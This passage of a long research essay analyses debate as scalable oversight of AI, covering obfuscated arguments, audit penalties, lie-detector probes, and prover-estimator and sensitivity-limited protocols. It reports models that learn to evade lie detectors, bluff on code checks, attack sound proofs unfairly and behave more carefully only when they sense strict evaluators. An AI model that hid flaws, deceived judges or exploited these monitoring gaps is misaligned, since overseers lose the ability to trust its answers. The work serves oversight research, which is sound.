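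Debaters usually generate their own arguments during training, so GRPO is the closer comparison. A developer could instead train them on a fixed set of arguments, but the debaters would then get less practice at answering one another, which is much of the point of debate.

The experiment also supports keeping a separate check out of training. Many answers from the model that lied 93% of the time scored just below the detector's threshold but well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught many of them but caused more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch over 90% of lies, along with separate monitoring that plays no part in training.

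They tested fairly small models, with at most 8 billion parameters, on one set of examples, and saw no clear trend with size. They expect larger models to need fewer examples to discover what a detector misses, though detectors also work better on larger models. Anyone with the background information could also easily confirm the lies. Few audits of long arguments are likely to reach a detection rate of 90%.

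GRPO creates a further problem for heavy penalties. The usual version generates a group of answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose seven of eight arguments get the same reward and an audit catches the eighth. Its rescaled reward is about −2.6 whether the penalty was 10 or 10,000. The deterrence condition relies on a heavier penalty to make up for rare detection, and the rescaling removes most of the extra weight. Developers can skip the division, but a penalty thousands of times larger than the other rewards tends to make training unstable.

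### What happens when models train by debating

The models in the lie-detector experiment had no opponent. In debate, an opponent looks for flaws in every argument, which may remove many of them before any audit. A post by Google DeepMind's alignment team, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, gives some support for this. (RLAIF is training in which an AI system supplies the rewards.) The team trained models on mathematics problems with known answers. When a single model trained directly on an AI judge's verdicts, its rewards kept rising, but its accuracy improved only briefly and then fell. The table of hidden flaws above shows much the same pattern. Training by debate reduced the problem.

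Training on such verdicts assumes that a model's opinion of an answer it has been shown reflects whether the answer is correct. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) criticises this assumption. An opponent helps only if it can give the judge a better basis for its verdict.

In a small experiment from July 2026, one copy of a model proposed solutions to competition mathematics problems, another copy criticised them, and a weaker model judged. The proposer's accuracy on new problems rose during training. It ended up higher than when the proposer trained on the judge's verdicts without a critic, but lower than when it trained on the correct answers. However, the judge got worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. It rejected more and more correct solutions because the critic had learned to attack every solution harshly, for instance by calling a sound proof incomplete.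 In the longer version of the debate, the critic sometimes agreed with the solution at first, then attacked it in its last statement, when the proposer could no longer reply.

The experiment had one training run per condition and no audits or extra penalties, so it can't show how debaters would respond to them. It does show that the debaters' answers and the judge's verdicts can move in opposite directions, which is another reason to measure accuracy separately. It also shows a gap in a scheme that punishes only flawed arguments for an answer, because here the false claims were the critic's complaints, and nothing discouraged them. The developer could penalise unfounded criticism too, but the auditor would then have to establish that the criticised argument is sound. For a long argument in which every step must hold, that means checking every step.

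Wrong verdicts can do damage out of proportion to their number. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, treat debate as a learning problem. In each round the debaters receive a question, propose an answer, argue about it and hear the judge's verdict. They don't know in advance how the judge decides and are never told the correct answer. Lechner and colleagues count how many wrong answers the debaters propose across rounds.

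In one example, the correct answer is either always yes or always no, and the debaters only have to find out which. If the judge follows its rule without error, they can do this with fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long the debates go on. If the judge gives an average of k wrong verdicts, there are cases in which every strategy averages at least 1.5k mistakes, or 300 mistakes when k is 200.

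The ratio can be much worse in harder problems. For any d, Lechner and colleagues construct a problem that debaters can learn with at most d mistakes when the judge is perfect, but in which k wrong verdicts force them to make a number of mistakes proportional to k times d. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after each round, a good method makes only slightly more than k mistakes in the long run. A debater doesn't see the correct answer, so it can't easily tell a wrong verdict from a right one.

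Lechner and colleagues built these problems to show how much harm wrong verdicts can do, so the damage in a typical debate may be smaller. The theorems about wrong verdicts also assume that the two debaters cooperate. Competition isn't necessarily safer. In another example, competing debaters get half of all answers wrong even with a perfect judge, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake.

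A wrong verdict in this theory means that the judge failed to apply its own rule. A judge who accepts an obfuscated argument may have correctly judged every step it saw but never seen the false one. The theorems therefore apply most directly to false alarms and to steps that a judge or auditor misreads. A false alarm in an audit is a wrong verdict that carries a heavy penalty, so when training preserves the size of the penalty, a few false alarms could badly distort what an honest debater learns.

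## Auditing the answer or the debater's knowledge instead of the argument

In all the audits so far, the auditor searches an argument for its faulty step. An auditor could instead check whether the answer is wrong, or whether the debater is asserting something it believes to be false. The near-zero detection probabilities apply only to the search for a faulty step.

In the RSA-2048 example, a quick primality test exposes the wrong answer without finding the false claim. In each round of Miller–Rabin, a standard test, a prime always passes and a composite number has at most a one-in-four chance of passing. A wrong answer therefore has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of passing 20 rounds. If δ is redefined as the chance that an audit exposes a wrong answer, then δ is practically 1 and the false-alarm rate f is zero. With one debate in twenty audited, a penalty of 20g is enough to deter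 the debater. An audit that checked 20 of 1,024 ranges for the factor would need a penalty about 50 times as large.

This doesn't contradict the limit that Li and colleagues proved, which applies only to auditors who rely on human verdicts about the steps.

### Ways to check an answer

The developer can mix in questions whose answers it already knows, without telling the debaters which ones. Suppose these make up 2% of questions and the developer always catches a wrong answer to them. Then a = 2% and δ = 1, so L must be at least 50g. Nobody has to read the argument, so a debater gains nothing by adding a million steps to it. A debater that gives 100 wrong answers also has an 87% chance of being penalized at least once, which is often enough for the penalty to affect training.

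These questions are easy to use once written, but the developer has to keep replacing them because debaters may memorise the answers. Answer keys also contain mistakes. If 5% of the answers to a set of yes-or-no questions are wrong, the penalty rises to about 56g and an honest debater loses about 0.06g per debate, which is tolerable.

For some questions, such as whether a drug will pass its trial or a repair will stop a machine from failing, the developer can wait for the outcome. That may take months, though, and by then the developer may have retrained the debater several times. Outcomes are also noisy. Suppose the correct answer is that a drug will probably pass, and such drugs pass 70% of the time. An audit that penalises whichever debater the result contradicts has a δ of 70% and an f of 30%. If it covers 2% of debates, the penalty has to be 125g, and an honest debater loses 0.75g per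 debate on average. The developer could have debaters state probabilities and apply a scoring rule, as Barnes and Christiano did for uncertain claims, but a single outcome is still weak evidence about a probability.

A costly independent investigation, such as an experiment or a review by specialists, can settle questions that have no answer key and no early outcome to check against. If an investigation costs a hundred times as much as an ordinary judgement, investigating 1% of debates doubles the cost of judging. Deterrence then requires a penalty of 100g, assuming the investigation is reliable. It makes sense to investigate a few debates thoroughly, because half an experiment may reveal nothing. The main weakness is that investigators may share the judge's misconceptions. Where no experiment is possible, they may also end up assessing arguments again.

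Solving the question again by another route often takes much less work. A second AI system could answer every question without seeing the debate. If it is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, whatever the debater answers, a penalty of 1.25g deters dishonesty and an honest debater loses about 0.13g on average. But if the questions are so hard that the second system is right only 55% of the time, the penalty must be 10g and an honest debater loses 4.5g on average, so it would do better to concede. A second copy of the same model is also likely to repeat the debater's mistakes. If it does so often enough, δ falls below f and right answers are penalised more often than wrong ones.

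### When a check works in only one direction

Some checks can refute one answer but not the other. Tests, for example, can prove that a program has a bug, but not that it has none. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, built a training task around this asymmetry. A small model reads a Python function and says whether it is correct or buggy. Answering "correct" earns a reward of b, and nobody checks the answer. If the model answers "buggy", it must also give an input on which the function fails, and it earns a reward of r if the function does fail on that input.

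When a program has a bug, answering "correct" is a bluff that always earns a reward of b. Looking for the bug earns p·r on average, where p is the model's success rate and r is the reward for finding it, so the model should stay honest when p·r is greater than b. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule on programs, logic problems and school mathematics. One of their models started with a p of 0.735, so r had to be more than 1.36 times b. No run with p·r above b ended with the model bluffing most of the time. Some runs slightly below the threshold also stayed honest, because training improved the model's success rate before bluffing became dominant.

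Where no audit can expose a wrong answer, the developer can still give a larger reward for an answer that a check can confirm. But too large a reward can lead to wrong answers. When p·r was three times b, the two code models called about half of the correct programs buggy. When p·r was twice b, they recognised correct programs about as often as before training.

Bottman and Oblomkov left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and they note that including it moves the threshold. For known-answer questions, it could move it a long way. Suppose a debater answers every question wrongly half the time, and a wrong answer earns g more before any penalty. Without the division, a penalty of 50g on the 2% of questions with known answers exactly offsets the average gain. With the division, the 49g difference between right and wrong answers on those questions changes the model no more than the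 difference of g on the other 98%, so the other 98% outweigh them. The developer would need known answers for more than half of the questions, however large the penalty.

### Deterrence on questions nobody can check

People want debate mainly for questions they can't check in any of these ways. When a check is available, the developer could often train on its result and skip the debate. Known-answer questions therefore help only if the penalty also deters wrong answers to uncheckable questions. A debater that can tell the two kinds of question apart has no incentive to change its behaviour on the uncheckable ones.

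Even a rough ability to tell which questions have known answers weakens the penalty. Suppose 20% of all questions look easy and 80% look hard. The developer still knows the answers to 2% of all questions, made up of 1.9% that look easy and 0.1% that look hard. A wrong answer to a hard-looking question then has a 0.1/80, or one in 800, chance of being caught, so the penalty has to be 800g instead of 50g. If no hard-looking question has a known answer, no penalty is large enough to deter wrong answers to those questions.

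A language model probably has much of the information it would need to judge whether a person can check its answer. The method in *The LLM Already Knows* (2025) estimates how hard a question is for a model from the model's internal activity. How hard a question is for the model isn't quite the same as whether a person can check the answer, though, and a debater might not use the information.

Models can learn to act on information about who is checking, though. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, trained a model to judge whether a user's answer to a simple addition was correct. The reward for wrongly agreeing varied, and a label in the prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was. They then tested the model with a label it had never seen in training, for a completely strict evaluator. Its rate of wrongly agreeing was 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for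 a model trained without labels. The 21.6% is an average over nine training runs, three of which failed to produce the effect.

This is partly encouraging, because a developer could perhaps tell debaters that it will strictly audit every answer. But false agreement rose again when the label described a more suggestible evaluator. A debater that had learned to adjust to its evaluator in this way would be careful where it saw signs of a known answer and less careful elsewhere. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) describes earlier research on a similar worry, "weak-to-strong deception", in which strong models behave as a weaker supervisor expects but misbehave where the supervisor can't evaluate them.

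The best protection is to wait until the arguments are finished, pick debates for audit at random from the questions people really ask, and then investigate or wait for the outcome. Debaters then can't tell while arguing whether their debate will be picked, though they may still recognise questions that no investigation could settle.

For those questions, the developer has to hope that what debaters learn on other questions carries over. Barnes and Christiano saw relying on this generalisation as one of two ways forward if debaters can't find the flaws in large arguments. The other was to restrict debate to arguments whose flaws debaters can find. They thought machine learning experiments or theory would be a better way to study this generalisation than more debates between people.

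Recent experiments on a related question, whether training on easy problems improves performance on hard ones, have had mixed results. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used the scores of thousands of language models to sort the questions of six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty. Models trained on one level at a time improved mainly on neighbouring levels. On a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, models trained on the easiest level did well on other easy questions but much worse from about the middle level upwards. When the gap in difficulty was large, training sometimes made a model worse.

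*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) gives more reason to hope that training on easy problems helps with harder ones. In its experiments, such training helped with harder problems of the same kind under every method except plain supervised fine-tuning, which Kordi and colleagues used. GRPO, which is closer to how a developer would train debaters, generalised best. But the benefit was close to zero or negative when the same procedure appeared in a different representation. This matters because uncheckable questions may well differ from checkable ones in kind, not just in difficulty.

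Models trained to check answers have the same problem. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), a majority vote among several sampled answers to hard geometry problems was right 42.9% of the time. Using a checker trained only on easy and medium problems to help choose the answer raised accuracy by 3.3 percentage points, while checkers also trained on hard problems raised it by 10.5 points on average.

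None of these experiments measured honesty. A debater that already knows the right answer needs no new skill to give it, so honesty might carry over more easily than mathematical ability. But it might also carry over less well, because the judge may reward a wrong answer on uncheckable questions. The developer could remove that pressure by training only on questions with known answers and using debate on the others without rewards, but the debaters would then get no practice on the questions that matter most.

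It would also be hard to tell whether the approach had worked. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that to validate training on easy tasks, the developer needs a way to grade the hard ones. One of its suggestions for doing so is scalable oversight, which includes debate, so relying on generalisation to make debate trustworthy would be circular.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested ways of getting true answers from a model when nobody can label the hard questions. None of the methods was reliable, including those that learned from labelled easy questions. When the prompt mentioned that some character agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Canavan and colleagues warn that without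 correct answers for comparison, such a failure may go unnoticed until it does serious damage.

### Lie detectors as audits

An auditor can also look for signs that a debater doesn't believe its own answer. This requires no answer key and no search of the argument, and software can do it for every debate. Many detectors of these signs are probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. Others use the debater's answers to follow-up questions, or a second model that reads the reasoning the debater wrote before answering.

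Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested such detectors for UK AISI on models prompted to lie and models trained to deny a hidden behaviour. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers passed, so δ − f equals twice the balanced accuracy, minus one. The table shows the smallest penalty that deters if the developer runs the detector on every debate, calculated from their median results.

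| Detector | Accuracy on prompted lies | Penalty | Accuracy on trained liars | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer | 85% | 1.4g | 52% | 25g |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 81% | 1.6g | 65% | 3.3g |
| Classifier using unrelated questions | 85% | 1.4g | 50% | none is enough |

A model that read the written reasoning did better on the trained liars, scoring 82%. But Cooney and colleagues kept only lies in which that reasoning revealed the liar's belief, which favours this detector. They conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

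Most of these penalties look small beside the thousands of g that a hidden step can require. But when accuracy is low, a small error in estimating it changes the penalty a lot. If the true accuracy of the first probe on trained liars were 50.5% instead of 52%, the penalty would be 100g instead of 25g. Published figures can be off by more than 1.5 points. Cooney and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment that had reported catching at least 96% of lies with a false-alarm rate of 1%. They found a discrepancy in how its code set the threshold, and after correcting it they caught 73.2%.

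*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) found lower detection rates on a varied collection of lies. With thresholds that flagged 1% of the honest answers, the best result across six detectors and four models was 47% of the lies caught, which corresponds to a penalty of about 2.2g. The collection includes cases where a model falsely denies knowing the answer to a dangerous question. Some detectors responded mainly to the wording of a denial, so they had trouble telling a false "I do not know the answer" from a true one.

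Cooney and colleagues didn't train their models to evade the detectors. Penalizing a model when a detector flags it can teach the model to evade that detector, as Cundy and Gleave found. A detector that isn't used to set rewards doesn't deter anything, but it may keep working. In one of Bottman and Oblomkov's logic tasks, a probe fitted before training could still recover the truth from a model that had largely stopped giving honest answers.

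### Debaters that don't know whether they are right

A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false, so the tests check that the model can give the correct answer. Cooney and colleagues included prompted lies only for questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. One test in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model gets a statement wrong when told to deceive but right otherwise. The detection rates therefore don't cover debaters that can't answer correctly.

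Barnes and Christiano's recipe for obfuscated arguments starts with a debater that has to defend an answer that "may or may not be true", using sub-claims it is also unsure of. It could therefore defend a wrong answer without asserting anything it believes is false. The formal model in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* includes a similar case, in which the debater's own knowledge returns "I don't know" for every sub-question and the debater gives definite answers anyway.

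In the RSA-2048 case, the debater knows that its answer is false. A detector might catch the lie when the debater states that answer, but not when it makes claims about particular ranges. A debater that doesn't know the answer misleads the judge only about its confidence. An auditor could ask it whether it knows that its answer is right and check whether the reply is a lie.

Al Zami and colleagues tried something close to this. They compared a model's internal activity on questions it could answer with its activity on questions nobody can answer, following every question with the same scripted denial of knowledge. The difference separated lies from honest denials on two of the four models, and narrowly on a third. But the method may not work on a bluffing debater, which claims knowledge it lacks rather than denying knowledge it has.

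Methods that try to read the truth directly from a model may also give confident verdicts on questions that have no objectively correct answer. Canavan and colleagues tested such methods on a mix of political value judgements and solutions to mathematics problems. The methods were about as confident about the politics as about the mathematics.

Assigning sides makes detection even harder. A debater told to defend an answer is playing a role, and Cooney and colleagues warn that role-playing may lead a model to sincerely adopt the false belief.

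### Right answers with bad arguments

An answer audit never penalises a bad argument for a right answer, and Barnes and Christiano's recipe for obfuscated arguments works for right answers too. Suppose a debater guesses yes or no at random and builds an obfuscated argument for its guess. Half of its answers are right, so if the auditor knows the answers to 2% of questions, the probability of catching the debater is 1%, and the penalty needed to make it concede rises from 50g to 100g. If its guesses are right 90% of the time, the penalty needed is 500g.

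Honest debaters also make mistakes, and one that is right 90% of the time would lose g per debate at a penalty of 500g, as much as the guesser. When guesswork and careful argument are equally accurate, an answer audit penalizes them equally on average, so no penalty can make a debater prefer the careful argument.

A flawed argument for a true answer can mislead anyone who reuses its reasoning, though the flaw may not matter to someone who needs only the answer. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Percy Heawood found the flaw in 1890, but the theorem was true, as Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976. An audit of the answer would have passed Kempe's proof, and a mathematician who reused its faulty step could have "proved" something false.

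Barnes and Christiano want an AI system to make correct recommendations and to tell people which expected consequences led to them. An auditor who confirms that a recommended plan achieved its goal still doesn't know whether the system left out some of those consequences.

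## Changing the debate rules so that an unlocated flaw does not win

Audits don't change the debate rules, under which an honest debater loses if it can't name the false sub-claim, even when it knows that the conclusion is wrong. Since 2023, three papers have proposed rules under which it could still win. Jonah Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind is an author of all three. Each set of rules makes some true arguments harder to win with, either because they are too long or depend on too many things being right.

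### Writing out every step

The simplest rule is that a debater can't leave anything out. In doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023, a debate runs as follows:

1. One debater writes down every step that leads to its answer.
2. The other debater names one step that it considers wrong, along with the earlier steps that this one relies on.
3. The judge checks only that step. The first debater wins if the step is correct and loses if it isn't.

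If the answer is wrong, at least one step doesn't follow from the steps it relies on. The honest opponent can find that step by working through the problem independently and comparing the results. This takes about as much computing as solving the problem did, and the method works even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. The judge's work hardly grows with the length of the argument.

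RSA-2048 shows how this stops an obfuscated argument. A judge can't directly check a claim such as "there is no factor below X", so a dishonest debater arguing that the number is prime has to split the claim into single divisions. There are about 10^308 of them, too many to write out. The honest debater can show that the number is composite by running a test that takes about 2,000 squarings and proving that the test works. Its opponent then has to name the squaring or the line of the proof that it disputes, and it loses if it only says that there must be an error somewhere.

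The detection probability δ is close to 1 here, because the opponent leads the judge to the false step. If the developer can obtain a human verdict in only one debate out of twenty, a penalty of 20g is enough to deter a debater from hiding a flaw, however many steps the argument has.

But the debaters have to write those steps. An argument with five levels and 99 sub-claims at every split has 9.5 billion of them at the bottom. Li and colleagues point out that doubly-efficient debate would need only one human verdict in such a case, but the debaters' work would still grow with the size of the whole tree, which they consider infeasible in most cases. To defend a large software change, a debater would have to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Much of the original proposal's appeal was that debaters had to expand only one path.

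Some answers may have no written argument short enough to be manageable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a very capable AI system might reach an answer through reasoning that people couldn't check even if they read every step. They also assume that the debaters can predict human verdicts very accurately, which may overestimate their ability.

People often disagree about a single step, so the same paper has a version of the rules for uncertain verdicts. In one of its examples, the first debater reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Before leaving out a study, the debater might state that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If the opponent disputes this, the developer asks a number of people, and the first debater wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

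The number of people needed grows with K², where K measures how far the final answer can shift when every individual verdict shifts slightly. With the paper's constants, even K = 1 requires about 20 million verdicts on the disputed step. A tighter analysis could presumably reduce that figure a great deal, but it would still grow with K². If a thousand steps all have to hold, K can be around 1,000, which makes the judge's work a million times greater than when K = 1. Writing everything out therefore works well for long, fragile arguments only where people agree about each step.

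### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics is the best case, because software can check every line of a proof. A debater writes the proof in the formal language of a program called Lean, which accepts it only if each line follows from the rules. Nobody has to search for the faulty step in an invalid proof. The check takes little enough computation to run on every debate, so the audit probability a and the detection probability δ are both close to 1, and a penalty slightly larger than g is enough to deter a debater from hiding a flaw. An honest debater can run Lean before submitting its proof, so false alarms are not a risk for it.

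Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. A debater could prove a theorem that differs from the intended one in some small condition. People still have to read the statement and the definitions behind it, but these are usually much shorter than the proof.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote a Lean version of their theorem about uncertain verdicts, mainly to learn Lean. They advise readers who are unsure to trust the Lean version, in which some constants differ from those in the paper.

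A proof in ordinary mathematical language doesn't have this protection. Anyone relying on a long one written by an AI system still has to check it for flaws, which is the problem debate was meant to help with. For most questions outside mathematics, such as whether a plan is wise, no formal proof is available.

### Making the prover show that a probability is wrong

Prover-estimator debate follows a single path, as the original proposal did, but changes who has to find the flaw. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presented the method in June, and the current version of the full paper dates from July 2026. One debater, the prover, answers the question and splits claims into sub-claims. The other, the estimator, states how likely the sub-claims are to be true, but never has to say which one is false. The prover earns a reward only by showing that the estimator's probabilities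 are wrong.

A debate has these steps:

1. The prover answers yes or no, and the estimator states the probability that the right answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right. It then splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. The estimator gives a probability to every possible combination of true and false sub-claims.
4. A random draw from those probabilities picks one combination, and a fixed rule determines whether it would make the current claim true. The prover gains if the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction it predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
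5. The prover chooses a sub-claim, and the debate repeats steps 2 to 4 with it.
6. At the bottom, a human verdict replaces the random draw.

Before that last verdict, a copy of the prover that hasn't seen the debate supplies the facts for the person to judge. This stops the prover from adjusting the facts to suit the path the debate took.

Suppose a wrong answer rests on ten sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Under the original rules, the honest debater has to pick one and picks a true one nine times out of ten. As an estimator, it can say that one of the ten is false and that each is equally likely to be false, which gives every sub-claim a 90% chance of being true.

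The prover has to choose a sub-claim and say which way the estimate is wrong. If it says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 when the sub-claim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. On average it earns

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

It earns the same by saying that 90% is too high. To earn more, it would need some information about where the false sub-claim is.

Splitting the argument further doesn't help the prover. If the prover divides the chosen sub-claim into ten more, the estimator gives each a 99% chance of being true, because the flaw is under the chosen sub-claim only one time in ten, and then in only one of its ten parts. With q sub-claims per split, the estimator's typical error is 1/q after one round and 1/q² after two. With q = 10, it is one part in 100,000 after five rounds.

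The estimator has to give probabilities for combinations because sub-claims can depend on one another. If it treated the ten sub-claims as independent, all ten would be true in 0.9^10, or 35%, of draws. That would contradict its earlier conclusion that the answer is wrong, and the prover could exploit the contradiction. If the estimator instead puts all its probability on combinations with exactly one false sub-claim, the answer is wrong in every draw.

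In the RSA-2048 example, the estimator can run a primality test to confirm that the number has factors, then spread the probability of a factor over the ranges. To show that one of those probabilities is badly wrong, the prover would have to know which range contains the factor, so the prover now has to solve the hard problem.

### Protecting an honest prover from false doubts

An estimator can also cast doubt on a true argument. Suppose the conclusion needs all ten sub-claims, and all ten are true. A dishonest estimator can say that exactly one is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. That would make the conclusion false, although each probability is only 10 percentage points too low. If every level of the argument is like this, the error shrinks to one part in 100,000 after five rounds. The honest prover can win no more than that, which is hardly more than a dishonest prover wins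 with an obfuscated argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require stability. A split is ρ-stable if, for every ε, whenever each sub-claim has at most an ε chance of differing from the truth, the conclusion has at most a ρ·ε chance of being wrong. The smallest such ρ is the sensitivity, which is 10 in the example above.

The stakes also grow by a factor of ρ in every round. With ρ = 4 and five rounds of splitting, a dishonest estimator that denies a true answer avoids a payment of 1/4,096 at the start. To keep its estimates consistent, it must be wrong about some sub-claim by at least 1/4 after one round, 1/16 after two, and 1/1,024 after five. An honest prover follows the largest error until a human judges it, and the estimator then loses at least 1/1,024. If the estimator gives inconsistent estimates along the way, the prover collects at least as much from the inconsistency. Either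 way, the estimator loses at least four times what it saved.

This condition changed in the July 2026 version because an earlier version defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. The earlier definition used conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that a sub-claim is true given the answers to others. The corrected one limits changes in marginal probabilities, meaning the chance that each sub-claim is true on its own. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the mistake and are now co-authors.

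Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the error only in these general terms, but the false story about ten sub-claims suggests why the difference matters. In that story, each sub-claim by itself has a 90% chance of being true, which is close to the truth. But if the other nine are true, the tenth is certainly false, which is as far from the truth as possible. A definition based on conditional probabilities could rule out such a story as too extreme, although the protocol can punish the estimator only for being 10 points off.

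### What the prover-estimator theorem guarantees

The corrected theorem has two parts, one for each debater. If an honest prover can answer every sub-claim correctly and every split is ρ-stable, it earns at least

1/ρ^(k+1)

on average after k rounds of splitting, whatever the estimator does. For any prover, honest or not, there is also an estimator that keeps its average payoff across questions to at most

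(share of questions answered correctly)/ρ^(k+1) + η,

where η is a margin that shrinks as the estimator gets more computing power. The second part doesn't require stability, so a fragile argument can't help a dishonest prover.

With ρ = 4 and k = 5, the honest prover's guaranteed payoff is only 1/4,096, so a prover that gives wrong answers to a tenth of the questions loses about 0.00002 on average. Training has to make it respond to that difference. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that debaters trained close enough to equilibrium will answer nearly all questions correctly. To guarantee more than 95% in this example, the proof requires each debater to be within about two millionths of its best possible payoff, and the honest arguments to meet the conditions on all but about one question in 400,000. These requirements are sufficient but not necessary, so training might succeed with less.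 But they are much stricter than anything a developer could check.

The size of the estimator is another concern, because the theorem's bound grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims in each split. This factor is about a billion for ten sub-claims and about 10^89 for the 99 published papers in the earlier majority-vote example. Debaters would have to split claims into only a few parts at a time.

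The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but not how to build one. Its method starts with equal probabilities and corrects them whenever the prover could tell them from the truth, which requires knowing the truth. A developer has to hope that ordinary training finds something similar. The estimator also depends on the prover it faces, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating it several times for each update to the prover.

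The limit on a dishonest prover also holds only on average over questions. A dishonest prover can still win a particular debate, so the result of one debate doesn't establish that the winning answer is right.

### Rejecting arguments that are too sensitive

Li and colleagues proposed a simpler protocol in October 2026. Its opponent doesn't have to estimate whether any sub-claim is true:

1. The first debater answers the question, splits its claim into sub-claims and gives an answer to each. It loses at once if those answers don't support its conclusion.
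2. The opponent calculates the sensitivity of the split. If it is above a limit ρ set in advance, the first debater loses at once.
3. Otherwise, the opponent picks a sub-claim at random, using weights from the sensitivity calculation, and the debate continues with that sub-claim.
4. After k rounds, a person judges the last sub-claim. The first debater wins if it answered that one correctly.

With a limit of 4, the first debater can still argue that 66 of 99 papers support its claim, and the debate then moves on to one of the 66. If the debater says only 50 do, it loses immediately.

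Whenever the claim under discussion is false, the weights give the opponent at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a sub-claim that the first debater answered wrongly. A first debater that gives a wrong answer therefore loses with probability at least ρ^(−k).

For ρ = 4 and k = 5, this probability is 1 in 1,024. If the developer runs the protocol once per question, the penalty for a wrong answer has to be 1,024g. Alternatively, it can run the protocol repeatedly on the same question and reject the answer after a single loss. Catching a wrong answer with 99% probability then takes about 4,700 runs. The next table shows both figures for different sensitivity limits, with five rounds in each case.

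| Sensitivity limit (ρ) | Chance of catching a wrong answer in one run | Smallest penalty that deters | Runs for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 32 | 32g | about 145 |
| 4 | 1 in 1,024 | 1,024g | about 4,700 |
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000g | about 460,000 |
| 50 | 1 in 312.5 million | 312.5 milliong | about 1.4 billion |

If the payoff range is too small for a penalty of 1,024g, the developer has to repeat the debate. With payoffs between −1 and 1 and a payoff of 0 for conceding, the catch probability has to be at least one half, which takes about 710 runs.

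This guarantee is stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate in two ways. First, it applies to each question, not just on average. Second, each debater can play its honest strategy without knowing what the other will do, because an honest first debater with a stable argument always wins and the opponent only has to follow the weights. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

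However, the protocol makes no use of what the opponent knows about the subject. In effect, it is a carefully weighted random audit of every debate, and the old difficulty returns as the factor ρ^k. The lower bound from the same paper means that no other protocol can do much better as long as the only way to learn a human verdict is to ask for it. A developer could at least let the opponent pick a sub-claim based on a hunch about where the flaw is. This does not hurt an honest first debater, since it wins whichever sub-claim the opponent picks.

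Li and colleagues assume that the final human verdict is right. If people wrongly reject one true step in a thousand, an honest debater facing a penalty of 1,024g again loses about g per debate on average. If the developer instead repeats the debate 4,700 times, a true answer has a 99% chance of losing at least once, so every rejected step would need a second, independent verdict.

### True arguments that lose

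An honest debater can know the right answer and why it is right, yet still lose under the two newer protocols because its argument is too sensitive. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safe choice, because prover-estimator debate can't tell true and false arguments apart when both are unstable. A prover needs only one stable argument, and training should teach it to look for one, though for some questions there may not be one.

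The sensitivity limit still allows some arguments in which every step must hold. If each claim needs four sub-claims to be true, ρ is exactly 4, so five rounds allow a chain of up to 1,024 steps. Both a short proof and an obfuscated argument of the same length can pass. Arguments the size of Barnes and Christiano's physics examples, with a few dozen steps, would need only one or two hundred runs. The protocol rejects chains of more than 1,024 steps unless the developer raises the limit or allows more rounds, and either change lowers the chance of catching a wrong answer.

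A rejection for sensitivity is not evidence of whether the answer was right. A developer who adds extra penalties to these protocols should therefore treat such a rejection as a concession and not penalize the debater, because a penalty would discourage correct answers that depend on delicate arguments.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that most questions fall into one of two groups. The first is mathematical claims, which depend on every step being exactly right, and debaters could supply Lean proofs for these. The second is empirical claims, which prover-estimator debate could handle because they usually rest on many pieces of noisy evidence and small errors rarely overturn them.

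A legal contract doesn't fit this division well. Brown-Cohen and colleagues gave contracts in 2023 as an example of a task that needs better supervision, because every passage has to be right and misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions. Lean can't check whether a passage is right, because that takes human judgement, yet one wrong passage can make the whole contract fail. Software without a formal specification is similar, although good tests can make the case for it less fragile. Nobody has measured how many of the questions people care about are like this. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by robust arguments, which suggests that quite a few are.

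### Tests with trained models

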